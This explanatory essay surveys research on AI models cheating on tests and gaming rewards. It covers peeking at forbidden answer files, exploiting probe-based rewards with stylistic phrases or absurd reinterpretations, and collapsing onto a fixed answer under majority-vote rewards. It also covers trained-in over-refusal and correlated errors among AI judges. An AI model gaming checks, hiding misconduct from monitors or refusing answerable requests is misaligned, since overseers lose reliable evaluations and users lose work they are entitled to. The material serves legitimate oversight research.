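In July, the UK's AI Security Institute published results for five models on cybersecurity tasks. 茄子 (2026) reports in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report, that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1 per cent), GPT-5.5 in 54 (11.4 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 60 (12.6 per cent). The differences between these three could easily be chance. Two Claude models had lower rates, at 9.1 and 7.8 per cent. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the five models wouldn't admit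 to cheating when asked.

The strongest sign of improvement came in December 2026 from the AI safety company Gray Swan, which tested models in 25 scenarios across 11 environments, repeating each variant five times. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Comparing developers doesn't show how much either company's models have changed, but the results show that a current model can be very capable and still rarely cheat on a test of this kind.

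A low rate of detected cheating could mean either that the model has stopped cheating or that it has become better at hiding it. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, and said that far fewer visible problems in a later model could be more concerning. ImpossibleBench mostly avoids this problem because its tasks can't be passed honestly, so a pass reveals cheating however well the model hides it. This method doesn't work for ordinary tasks, which a model can pass honestly.

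Models may keep trying to cheat even when cheating can't succeed. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave models new problems in an environment where the answers couldn't leak. Nearly every model still looked for leaked answers, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui attributes this to a shortcut the models learned in earlier training environments that did leak answers.

Other experiments support the idea that training contributes. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, using eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding. In one, a sales assistant could reach its quarterly quota only by recording invalid sales. All four models took opportunities to cheat more often after the training, by between 32 and 170 per cent. The average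 increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others, perhaps because so much of the training involved code. Part of the rise may reflect greater ability, since some models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat before the training.

### Cuckoos, food companies and learners

A cuckoo, a food company and a learner can all produce false cues, but different things limit them. The cuckoo is limited by its hosts, which also evolve, and both sides mostly change over generations. A warbler that raises a cuckoo loses its own brood, so natural selection favours warblers that are harder to deceive. *Host‐Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa* describes the result as an arms race, in which hosts have evolved to reject foreign eggs or chicks and parasites have evolved ways around these defences.

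Warblers can also get by with a crude rule because they don't choose how often they meet a cuckoo. Suppose 5 per cent of nests contain one. A warbler that feeds whatever calls loudest is right in the other 95 per cent, and being fooled this year doesn't lead it to look for a cuckoo next year. Now suppose a warehouse robot happens to lean on the scale in 5 per cent of its early attempts and gets a point each time. If leaning takes two seconds and shelving a box takes twenty, leaning earns ten times as many points per minute. Training will make leaning more common until the robot does little else. The sensor is as accurate as before, but the robot now spends its time where the sensor is wrong. Something similar happened, to a lesser degree, with the robot that Luo and colleagues trained, which opened the wrong drawer more and more often.

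A food company can test recipes on people and keep the ones that sell, so its products can change much faster than its customers' genes. The gut's response to sugar offers some protection against sweeteners our ancestors never encountered, but a company can sell real sugar instead. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* reports that fat also drives consumption through the gut, and connects the rise in processed foods high in sugar and fat with widespread metabolic disease. The tongue and the gut both detect these ingredients correctly, but eating more of them is no longer better, and another accurate sensor for sugar wouldn't help with that.

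A learner differs from both because it learns from the reward itself how to deceive the sensor. The closest animal parallel may be Horsfield's bronze cuckoo, whose chicks normally sound like those of their usual host, the superb fairy-wren. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* describes an experiment in which researchers moved newly hatched cuckoos to the nests of buff-rumped thornbills. Over the following weeks, the chicks changed their calls until they closely resembled young thornbills. Unlike the cuckoo, which adjusts to another animal's detector, a robot that learns to lean on its scale is adjusting to the detector used to train it, and everything it learns about the warehouse may help it do so.

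Evolution faced this problem too. Any animal that learns from taste could in principle learn to satisfy its tongue without feeding itself, but those that did would have left few descendants. A mouse's built-in sensors only had to withstand tricks that a mouse could discover, and a mouse can't make saccharin. The success of those sensors is therefore little evidence that similar ones would withstand a learner that can read its own scoring code. Humans are a better comparison, and they have made artificial sweeteners only since the nineteenth century. Many people choose diet drinks because the drinks taste sweet without supplying sugar. These people deceive an evolved sensor to pursue a learned goal, such as losing weight.

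In AI training, designers have to improve the sensor themselves, as natural selection does for the warbler. When a monitor catches a model exploiting a test, METR recommends repairing the test instead of penalising the model, because a penalised model might only learn not to get caught. The repair protects only against tricks that someone has noticed, and the model may make thousands of attempts between repairs.

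## What happens when a model is trained on readings of its own representations

Designers can base the reward on what a model already represents, instead of repairing a test each time a model finds a new way to game it. In theory, a belief-based reward removes an agent's incentive to deceive its own senses, if the reward function reads the belief correctly. In 2026 several teams tried something close to this by training language models on probe scores. Some of the models improved, while others learned to write wrong answers that scored well.

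### From a probe's score to a reward

Engineers fit a probe, for example one that scores harmful answers higher than harmless ones. A simple probe uses the difference between the two groups' average activations as a direction and measures how far a new text's activations lie along it. The model then writes new answers and the probe scores them. The training program can subtract this score from another reward or use it as the whole reward.

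The network that supplies the activations is the *reader*. It can be the model in training, a frozen copy of that model, or a separate model that processes the same text. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, explain why the choice matters. With one score per answer, their formula for how the average penalty changes with the model's weights is:

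∇ω = E[ρ(s)·∇log π(y)] + E[ρ′(s)·∇s]

Here y is an answer, π(y) is the probability that the model writes it, s is its probe score, and ρ turns the score into a penalty. E is an average over the answers the model writes, and ∇ is the rate at which a quantity changes with the weights. The formula has the same structure as the earlier one for wishful thinking, in which the robot's reward could rise through its behaviour or its perception.

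The term with π(y), the behaviour part, makes answers with high penalties less likely. The term with ∇s, the reading part, lowers an answer's score without changing its text.

Suppose a model writes a harmful answer half the time and refuses the other half, and the probe scores the harmful answer 0.9 and the refusal 0.1, for an average of 0.5. The behaviour part can lower the average to 0.1 by making the model always refuse. The reading part can also lower it to 0.1 by reducing the probe's score for the harmful answer to 0.1, while the model still writes that answer half the time.

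| Reader | Reading part | Can the same text's score change during training? |
|---|---|---|
| Current model, with gradients through the score | Present | Yes |
| Current model, with those gradients blocked | Absent | Yes, as a side effect |
| Frozen copy | Absent | No |
| Separate model | Absent | Only if engineers retrain it |

Blocking the gradients means treating each score as a constant during the update. This removes the direct pressure on the readings, but they still come from the current model's activations, which shift with every update.

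### Fewer hallucinations

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used a frozen copy to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight Google model, in five steps:

1. Gemma wrote long answers to questions from a set of about 20,000, on subjects such as biology, law and history.
2. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the checkable claims and searched the web to label each one as supported or hallucinated.
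3. Probes learned to find claims and predict these labels from Gemma's activations.
4. When the probes flagged a claim, the model in training chose whether to keep, retract or correct it, and wrote the retraction or correction.
5. Two more probes, also trained on Gemini's labels, scored the retractions and corrections using the original Gemma's activations. The reward was this score multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance, which the original Gemma gave in words.

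This is close to the learned-assessor design. Gemini supplies outside information, as the scale does, and the probes learn to predict Gemini's verdicts from a model's internal state.

The complete system produced 58 per cent fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of these 58 points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The remaining 13 came from the corrections and retractions themselves.

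If the original model made 100 false claims, the trained model writing on its own would make about 90, and the complete system would leave about 42. The system also generated 32 versions of each correction and used the probes to choose among them. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a web article about the same work, adds that inserted corrections alone reduced the untrained model's false claims by 24.9 per cent. Much of the overall reduction is therefore evidence that probes work well as monitors. The evidence that they work as rewards is the drop from 100 to about 90, plus some improvement in the corrections during training.

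The 10-point improvement seems real. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it hadn't simply become less informative. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9 per cent of the time, which suggests quality didn't suffer either. But Gemini also supplied the probes' labels, and the evaluation reused much of the labelling procedure. If Gemini consistently misjudged some kind of claim, the probes could learn the mistake and the evaluation would miss it. Prasad and colleagues checked many of the labels by hand to reduce this risk.

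Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps with this method cost about $3,818. Having Gemini check everything with web searches would have cost an estimated $344,064.

Prasad and colleagues also compared the probes with Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10, generating 256 corrections for each hallucination and using each method to choose one. The probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. This fits the idea that a model can represent something it doesn't report, though the comparison isn't quite fair, because the probes were trained on Gemini's labels and Gemma's ratings didn't use them.

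Both this work and the paper by Fel and colleagues come from Goodfire, a company that offers a platform called Silico for inspecting and altering what models learn. Goodfire has a commercial interest in showing that training on internal representations works.

### Peeking at the answer

Fel and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B a task with a forbidden shortcut. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. They told it only a range that contained the target, and instructed it not to open a file called target.txt, which held the exact number. The model could still find the target honestly, because it was always the lowest number in the range.

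A correct solution on attempt n earned 0.8 + 0.2/n, and failure earned nothing. The reward was the same whether or not the model had peeked. Within ten updates, ordinary training raised the share of attempts in which the model peeked from about 15 per cent to 100 per cent.

The researchers then subtracted a probe's score from the reward. They compared the highest reading in each attempt with those of other attempts at the same problem, so the penalty fell on the attempts that looked most like peeking. They tested three setups: the current model as the reader with gradients through the score, the current model without those gradients, and a frozen reader. In all three, peeking nearly stopped within about ten updates, and honest solving reached 96 to 98 per cent by the end of training. Replacing the probe with a random direction had no such effect. Removing every peeking attempt from the training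 data worked in only one of three runs.

They also tested the trained models on 512 chess puzzles, where a forbidden file contained the best move. None of the models had trained on this task.

| Training on the arithmetic task | Peeked at chess | Solved chess honestly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary reward | 99% | 1% |
| Penalty from the current model | At most 0.4% | 48–60% |
| Penalty from a frozen reader | At most 0.4% | 71% |

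The low rate of peeking at chess is good evidence that the models had learned something more general than avoiding one file. It is less clear why the frozen reader gave the best results. Fel and colleagues sometimes call it the frozen base model, but they describe it as Qwen3.6-35B, which is much larger than the model being trained. Its advantage could come from its size, from being frozen, or from both.

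The experiment also lacks a comparison with a simple sensor. A few lines of code can record when a model opens target.txt, and the researchers used such a record to measure peeking and filter attempts. They don't report using it to subtract a fixed penalty each time the model opened the file. That might have worked as well as the probe on the arithmetic task, though perhaps not on chess. A probe would be more useful for misconduct that is harder to define.

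After training, the researchers tested whether the original probe still worked by having each model process the same old transcripts. When gradients had flowed through the score, the probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57, close to chance. In the other models it stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. A newly fitted probe reached 0.97 to 0.98 on every model, so the information was still present in their representations. Training can therefore make a probe stop detecting what engineers built it to detect. An engineer who relied only on the old probe would have been nearly unable to detect peeking in a model trained with gradients through the score, even though that model had in fact stopped peeking.

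### Harmful answers

On the arithmetic task, the probe only adjusted a reward that already required correct solutions. Using the probe's score as the whole reward is a harder test.

Libon, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, trained models to be less harmful using a probe's score as the only alignment signal. They applied the probe to the current model's activations, let gradients flow through its score, and limited how far the model could drift on ordinary requests. Harmfulness remained high when the probe stayed fixed, but fell substantially when they kept updating the probe to match the changing model. Using a fixed probe on a changing model is very different from using one on a frozen copy of the model, because the activations it reads can still change.

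The improved models rarely refused requests, but often reinterpreted them in odd, harmless ways. When a user asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model explained that a "bomb" is a very tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The score specified only what the answer shouldn't contain, so the model could satisfy it without refusing.

Fel and colleagues repeated this experiment with Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct whose refusals had been removed. They compared Libon and colleagues' method with rewards that had no gradient through the score. The table gives the results for Mistral. Harmfulness runs from 0 to 1, and the last column is the original probe's AUROC on the trained model.

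| Method | Harmfulness | Safe requests answered | Original probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.70 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Preferences from a separate judge of the text | 0.25 | 92% | 0.86 |
| Current model, gradients through the score | 0.16 | 98% | 0.64 |
| Current model, no gradients through the score | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |
| Frozen copy | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |

The frozen copy did no better than the current model without gradients. This suggests that removing the gradients through the reading mattered more than freezing the reader, at least over the 50 updates of these runs. Another comparison supports this: the same kind of probe kept an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.86 when used as a plain reward, but fell to between 0.58 and 0.64 when used with gradients, whether or not the researchers kept updating the probe they trained against. Adding gradients through the current model's activations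 to an otherwise frozen design also lowered the original probe's AUROC, by 0.15 on Mistral and 0.10 on Llama.

The behavioural results are less impressive than the harmfulness scores suggest. The researchers chose checkpoints that answered at least 80 per cent of a set of safe requests, and Mistral's were right at this minimum. On safe requests not used in this selection, the model trained with the frozen copy answered only 67 per cent, down from 91 per cent before training. Some of the fall in harmfulness therefore came with a general tendency not to answer. The researchers also tried more kinds of settings for their own method than for Libon and colleagues', and ran each setting only once.

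With longer training, the frozen-copy models got worse. After 400 updates on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama, harmfulness was still about 0.01 and the original probe still worked, but Mistral answered only 40 per cent of safe requests and Llama only 58 per cent. Their replies to harmful requests had grown to the maximum length and consisted of moral lectures or strings of refusal phrases. Asked for a defamatory article about a president, Mistral replied in part, "I am not a lawyer and I strongly condemn any illegal activities."

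The frozen copy's reading of any given text had not changed, but the models had found useless texts that it scored as harmless. A frozen copy is like the scale under the warehouse shelf, in that its readings keep the same meaning but a learner can still search for whatever produces favorable ones.

### An accurate probe that made a model worse

A probe can be very accurate and still fail as a reward. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford course project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) used the same kind of arithmetic puzzle with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They had an exact checker for the solutions, so they could see when the probe was wrong.

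The researchers first trained the model with the checker. A probe on the model's activations at the end of its reasoning could then distinguish correct from incorrect solutions with an AUROC of 0.982. Using the probe to choose among 16 finished solutions to each puzzle gave an accuracy of 67.0 per cent, compared with 54.9 per cent for a single attempt.

Similar information seems to be common in language models. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) could predict from less than 1 per cent of the values in a layer whether a model would answer correctly. They used such predictions to guide a search for good answers, but didn't train the model on them.

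When Yeung and Ramaswamy used the probe's score as the entire reward, the average probe score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 over 100 updates, while the checker's score fell from 0.57 to 0.32. The two scores stayed close for about the first 30 updates, so a short trial would have missed the problem. A second run, which started from an earlier version of the model, went wrong almost immediately.

The probe had learned partly from style, because correct solutions in its training examples more often contained orderly phrases such as "step by step". The students counted seven kinds of these phrases. Before training on the probe, about 15 per cent of solutions contained at least three kinds, and the number of kinds was moderately correlated with correctness (0.32). By the end of the second run, every solution contained at least three, and the correlation had fallen to 0.03. One tidy solution was wrong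 because it was meant to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68 but gave (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84.

Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that an internal probe becomes less safe as training gains more access to it. Their result is also evidence against relying on blocked gradients alone. The reader was a frozen copy of the model, reloaded from the latest version each round, and the policy received each score as an ordinary reward, but the model could still exploit the probe through the text it wrote. A permanently frozen copy might have behaved differently, but the probe would still have scored orderly phrases higher.

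Multiplying the probe's score by the checker's prevented the collapse. A wrong solution could then earn at most 0.1, however high the probe scored it. The model got 61.1 per cent of its first answers right, compared with 58.3 per cent with the checker alone, but the difference was not statistically significant under the students' stricter analysis. So the probe was safe in this design but added little, and the design requires a checker, which designers often lack.

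It's hard to say exactly why Prasad and colleagues' model avoided such a collapse. It was about 24 times larger, its probes had learned from examples of good and bad corrections, and separate ratings limited the reward for nonsense. The peeking experiment also had an outside constraint, because solving the puzzle still determined most of the reward. The evidence for using a probe's score as the whole reward is much weaker. The students tested this on only one small model and one task, but Fel and colleagues' long runs with larger models also ended badly.

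### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

A model's own beliefs can supply the reward even without a probe. In one common method, the model answers each question many times, and every answer that matches the majority earns a point. The majority answer is a rough measure of the model's belief, so the source of the reward changes as the model is trained.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tried this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, using 32 answers per question. On two sets of mathematics problems, the model at its best did about as well on new tests as a model trained with the correct answers, and roughly twice as well as before training. The model can learn from this reward, even though it contains no outside information, because the majority answer is right more often than a single attempt.

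On a third, harder set, accuracy stopped improving after about 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, while the model's reward jumped. The model had begun writing essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer, whatever the question was.

Suppose a model answers a problem 32 times, and 14 of its answers are 12, ten are 15, and the rest are scattered. The 14 matching answers each earn a point because 12 is the most common answer, even if the correct answer is 15, and training then makes 12 more common. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under this kind of reward, the model converges on whichever answer it was already most likely to give. A model can also get full marks by answering 0 to every problem, since its answers will always match.

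*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, a 2026 paper, describes a 3-billion-parameter model that learned this strategy. In one case, the model worked out in its reasoning that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 after correctly deriving a formula for the speed of a wheel. Both answers earned the full reward. Training had taught the model not to give solutions it could still work out.

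Researchers have found ways to delay or prevent this. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when. *Co-rewarding* (2025) adds rephrased versions of the questions as a cross-check, and its voting accuracy stayed stable where that of ordinary majority voting fell sharply. But in October 2026, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* said the question of when training without labels works "remains unsettled".

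Taking the votes from a frozen copy would stop the collapse into a single answer, because the copy would still give different answers to different questions. But it would also keep repeating its original mistakes. If its majority answer to a problem was wrong, the learner would lose reward for getting the problem right.

### What a frozen copy can and can't do

A frozen copy solves the problem of shifting meanings that Everitt and colleagues raised. Its activations keep their meaning, so engineers can compare scores from the beginning and end of training, and training can't directly alter the reading. Goodfire's results suggest that reading from a frozen copy also helps keep the original probe usable on the model being trained. In the hallucination work, the reward probes selected good corrections equally well from the trained model's activations and the original's, so the company could run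 the finished system without the copy.

But a frozen copy reads the learner's text and forms its own representation of it, rather than reading the learner's beliefs. Suppose the warehouse robot learns during training that a certain rattle means a box has slipped behind the shelf. If the robot then reports that the box is in place, a copy from before that training may represent the report as true, even though the robot's current model represents the box as having slipped. Reading the learner was attractive mainly because it gave access to facts like this, which no sensor shows. A reward from a frozen copy keeps that access only for facts that the copy has also learned to recognise and can detect from its input.

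The gap grows as the learner improves. A probe on a copy frozen before the model learns chemistry may misjudge the model's later chemistry answers, even if it worked perfectly on the copy's own answers. The published experiments provide little evidence on this, because they mostly trained models for a few hundred updates on behaviour the original model could already recognise. Before training, Gemma could represent whether many of its claims were false, and Qwen could presumably recognise a forbidden file.

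Engineers can periodically replace the copy with a more recent one, but they then have to refit the probe, or at least check it, on examples with known answers. Libon and colleagues kept reusing the same labelled texts, which was enough for familiar kinds of harmful answers. Old labelled examples may not cover abilities that the learner has only just acquired, so somebody has to find out what really happened in new ones. In the warehouse, a scale can do this wherever there is one. Prasad and colleagues did it by using Gemini to search the web.

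## Whether separate judges make separate mistakes

A second judge, such as a scale or a web search, can correct the first only if the two make mistakes in different cases. A fairly inaccurate second judge can therefore be very useful, even when a more accurate one would be useless because it makes the same mistakes as the first.

Suppose that judge A, a good vision model, misses 2 per cent of bad outcomes. In other words, it approves 2 per cent of the attempts that leave no box on the shelf. Judge B, a scale, misses 20 per cent, and the robot gets its point only if both approve. If a and b are the miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the two judges' misses, the chance that both miss a bad outcome is

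P(both miss) = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)) = 0.004 + 0.056ρ

| Correlation | Bad outcomes that both miss | Share of A's misses that B catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.96% | 52% |
| 0.286 | 2% | 0% |

A correlation of 0.286 is the highest possible with these miss rates, though it may sound low. Out of 10,000 bad outcomes, A misses 200 and B misses 2,000, and at this correlation B misses all 200 that A misses. A also catches all 8,000 that B catches. At a correlation of −0.07, B would catch everything that A misses. Similarly, the gut's sugar sensor helps a mouse because its mistakes differ from the tongue's.

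The last column matters most once the robot has learned to fool A. If A misses every bad outcome the robot produces, only B can catch them, and it catches 80 per cent, 52 per cent or none, depending on the case.

### The cost of false alarms

A second judge with a veto also rejects some successful attempts. Suppose the robot makes 10,000 attempts and fails in 1,000, A approves every success and 20 of the failures, and B wrongly rejects 10 per cent of successes. If the judges' misses are unrelated, B stops 16 of the 20 failures but also denies reward to 900 successes. The veto is then worth having only if rewarding a failure does at least 56 times as much harm as failing to reward a success. If the misses have a correlation of 0.1, B stops about ten failures, and rewarding a failure must do at least about 87 times as much harm. The designers could have a person check the shelf whenever the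 judges disagreed, but with unrelated misses they would need 916 checks of attempts A had approved to find 16 failures.

False alarms can do more harm than these numbers suggest if they are concentrated in one kind of task. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. Among the 750 training questions, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 12 about the capitals of former states, but a strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama answered "I don't know" for 98 per cent of the 187 other such capitals it had previously got right. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly named 94 per cent of the capitals it had declined to name, so training had not erased the knowledge.

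To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance took a more lenient grader and changed only its verdicts on those 12 answers. Llama refused 5 per cent of the questions about the other capitals when the grader accepted all 12, and 90 per cent when it rejected them. Taking a majority vote of five judges didn't help. The vote rejected ten or eleven of the 12 answers, and the two models trained on it lost 85 and 95 per cent of the category. In the warehouse, a scale that barely registers light parcels might similarly teach the robot to leave them alone.

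### When the learner searches for both judges' misses

A miss rate depends on what the robot does, and training changes what the robot does, as when it learned to lean on the scale. Suppose the robot knows five tricks that fool A, and B detects four of them. If the robot uses all five equally often, B catches 80 per cent of its attempts at first. But only the fifth trick earns a point, so training makes the robot drop the other four, and B's catch rate falls to zero although B hasn't changed. B still helps, because the robot may take longer to find the fifth trick and may learn to shelve boxes first. But a low joint miss rate before training doesn't show that no trick fools both A and B.

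Training a model against one judge can also produce errors that other judges miss, even if they play no part in the training. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a Qwen model on school mathematics using its own verdicts as the reward. The answer format suppressed the model's reasoning and kept its accuracy at about 20 per cent. Training raised its approval of its own answers from 72 to 94 per cent, but the answers were no more accurate. Zhou also tested the answers on a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models that had not been involved in the training. The panel accepted an answer only if all three models agreed, yet it approved 44 per cent of the wrong answers before training and 55 per cent afterwards. The effect was weakest in this run, out of three.

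Using the panel as the reward doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Zhou tried it without success, and *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar failure when the reward was the average verdict of four models, three of them frozen. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising.

The judges' scores alone may not reveal whether they make the same mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no comparison among judges can identify an error they all share. If every judge overrates an answer by one point, they give the same scores that accurate judges would give an answer one point better. Averaging more judges' scores reduces the errors peculiar to each judge but not the shared one, so finding it requires checking the answer some other way. Under the paper's assumptions, the most a learner can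 gain from the judges' errors by choosing among K candidate answers grows in proportion to √log K. Increasing the candidates from ten to a million raises this limit by a factor of about 2.4.

### How often AI models share errors

Some earlier evidence concerns reward models, networks trained to predict which answers people prefer. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that groups of reward models were harder to exploit than single ones. Groups did better when their members had separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in later fine-tuning. But some exploits still worked because every member had similar error patterns.

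Language models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would probably also agree more than a third of the time, and shared training may not explain all of the overlap. However, more accurate models shared more errors even after the researchers accounted for company and, where they knew it, architecture. A judge without an answer key tends to approve a wrong answer it would have given itself, and the judges in this study overrated models weaker than themselves.

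In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues measured how much two models' answers agree beyond what chance would produce given their accuracy. All nine judges they tested gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama did better on a multiple-choice version with known answers, getting 51 per cent right to the smaller Qwen's 41 per cent. They also found that when a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels, it improved more on tasks where the two had been less alike.

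Later studies convert the overlap into an effective number of independent judges, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges on choosing the better of two answers. Their ρ was 0.21, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than five. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were equivalent to 2.2. All nine were wrong on the same 51 items (5.1 per cent), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

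The most capable judges shared more of their errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, but only 0.07 between a leading model and a weaker open-weight one. For models that interpret images, *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports correlations of 0.67 within a family of models and 0.53 between families. Putting some of these correlations into the two-judge formula, with A still missing 2 per cent, shows roughly what different second judges would add.

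| Second judge | Assumed miss rate | Correlation with A | Share of A's misses it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model from another company | 2% | 0.42 | 57% |
| Weaker open-weight model | 20% | 0.07 | 60% |
| Vision model from another family | 2% | 0.53 | 46% |
| Scale with unrelated errors | 20% | 0 | 80% |

On these assumptions, a judge that misses ten times as many bad outcomes can protect at least as well as a second leading model. The table is only an illustration, because the measured correlations come from tasks with much higher error rates, and preferring the worse of two answers isn't the same as missing a failure. The weaker judge would probably also raise more false alarms. In simple voting, accuracy can matter more than independence. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the three leading models from different companies reached 93.3 per cent accuracy by majority vote, while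 a panel of 11 strong and weak judges reached 91.5 per cent.

Judges that read models' internal states also make overlapping mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compares probes that use different models' internal states to judge whether a claim is true. A second probe exposed only between a third and two-fifths of the better probe's mistakes, and choosing models from different families made little difference.

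### What a judge would inherit from the learner's vision

In the warehouse, the judge mainly has to see what is on the shelf, and current models still make many of their simplest mistakes in vision. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 tasks that most people find easy. Errors of visual perception caused 73 per cent of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 per cent) and miscounting objects (23 per cent). The models also repeatedly had trouble with partly hidden or overlapping objects. A judge has to get these things right to tell whether a box is on a shelf or behind it.

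The models often failed on the same items. In one set of four closely related spatial problems, 15 of the 18 models failed the same problem, and the other three problems caused few failures. Thinking for longer didn't help much with vision. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its score for being right every time rose by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but by only 3 on visual ones.

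A judge that ran the robot's vision network, or a frozen copy of it, on the robot's camera feed would make nearly all the same mistakes. If the robot mistook a box behind the shelf for one on it, the robot would stop work and the judge would reward it for stopping. A second camera angle might correct some of these errors, and a model from another company would avoid others. A scale would make none of these errors, though it would make others. People would also make a good check, because different things are difficult for them than for models. Across 19 kinds of task, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64, and counting objects was among the easiest kinds for people and the hardest for models.

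These results probably exaggerate the problem. Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one model had failed, and the best model still answered 97.8 per cent correctly on a single try. The 73 per cent figure also relies on a language model's classification of the errors. Using a second model gave 72 per cent, but the two models might agree because they make the same mistakes.

### What engineers learned about independent safeguards

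Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from one specification, and the majority output is used. The method relies on the programs failing independently, which Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). People at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program, which the researchers ran through a million tests. The programs were extremely reliable individually, but more than one failed on the same test substantially more often than independence would predict.

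One likely reason is that different programmers find the same parts of a problem hard. If so, using separate people or companies isn't enough to make their errors independent, which fits the later results on language models. Also, nothing in the experiment searched for inputs that would make several versions fail, as a learner might. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes new interest in the method now that language models have made extra versions easy to produce. Versions written by one model may well share even more faults than versions written by 27 people.

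Designers also can't easily check in advance whether two safeguards fail independently. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. The warehouse designers would face a milder version of this problem, because if they collected 100 known bad outcomes, A would miss about two, far too few to estimate how often B misses the same ones.

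Process plants, such as refineries, follow a rule that doesn't require estimating a correlation. Suppose the control system uses a tank's only level sensor to decide when to stop the pump, and the same sensor triggers the emergency cut-off. If the sensor sticks at "half full", the pump overfills the tank and the cut-off does nothing, so one fault both causes the emergency and disables the protection against it. Under IEC 61511, the international standard for such safety systems, a device shouldn't do both jobs if its failure could have this double effect, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.

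The robot's camera plays the role of the control sensor, since the robot uses it to decide when a box is in place. A judge that relies on the same camera can fail at the same moment and for the same reason. The rule is therefore a good argument for adding a scale, or at least a second camera. However, the rule deals with faults, and a robot, unlike a pump, might also learn to tamper with the sensor used to check it.

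### A separate judge that understands more

A separate judge could also be very capable. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals. One use would be as a guardrail on AI agents. It would estimate the harm from each proposed action and block the action if the estimate was too high. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this might not guarantee safety, especially if the agent hides its goals or behaviour.

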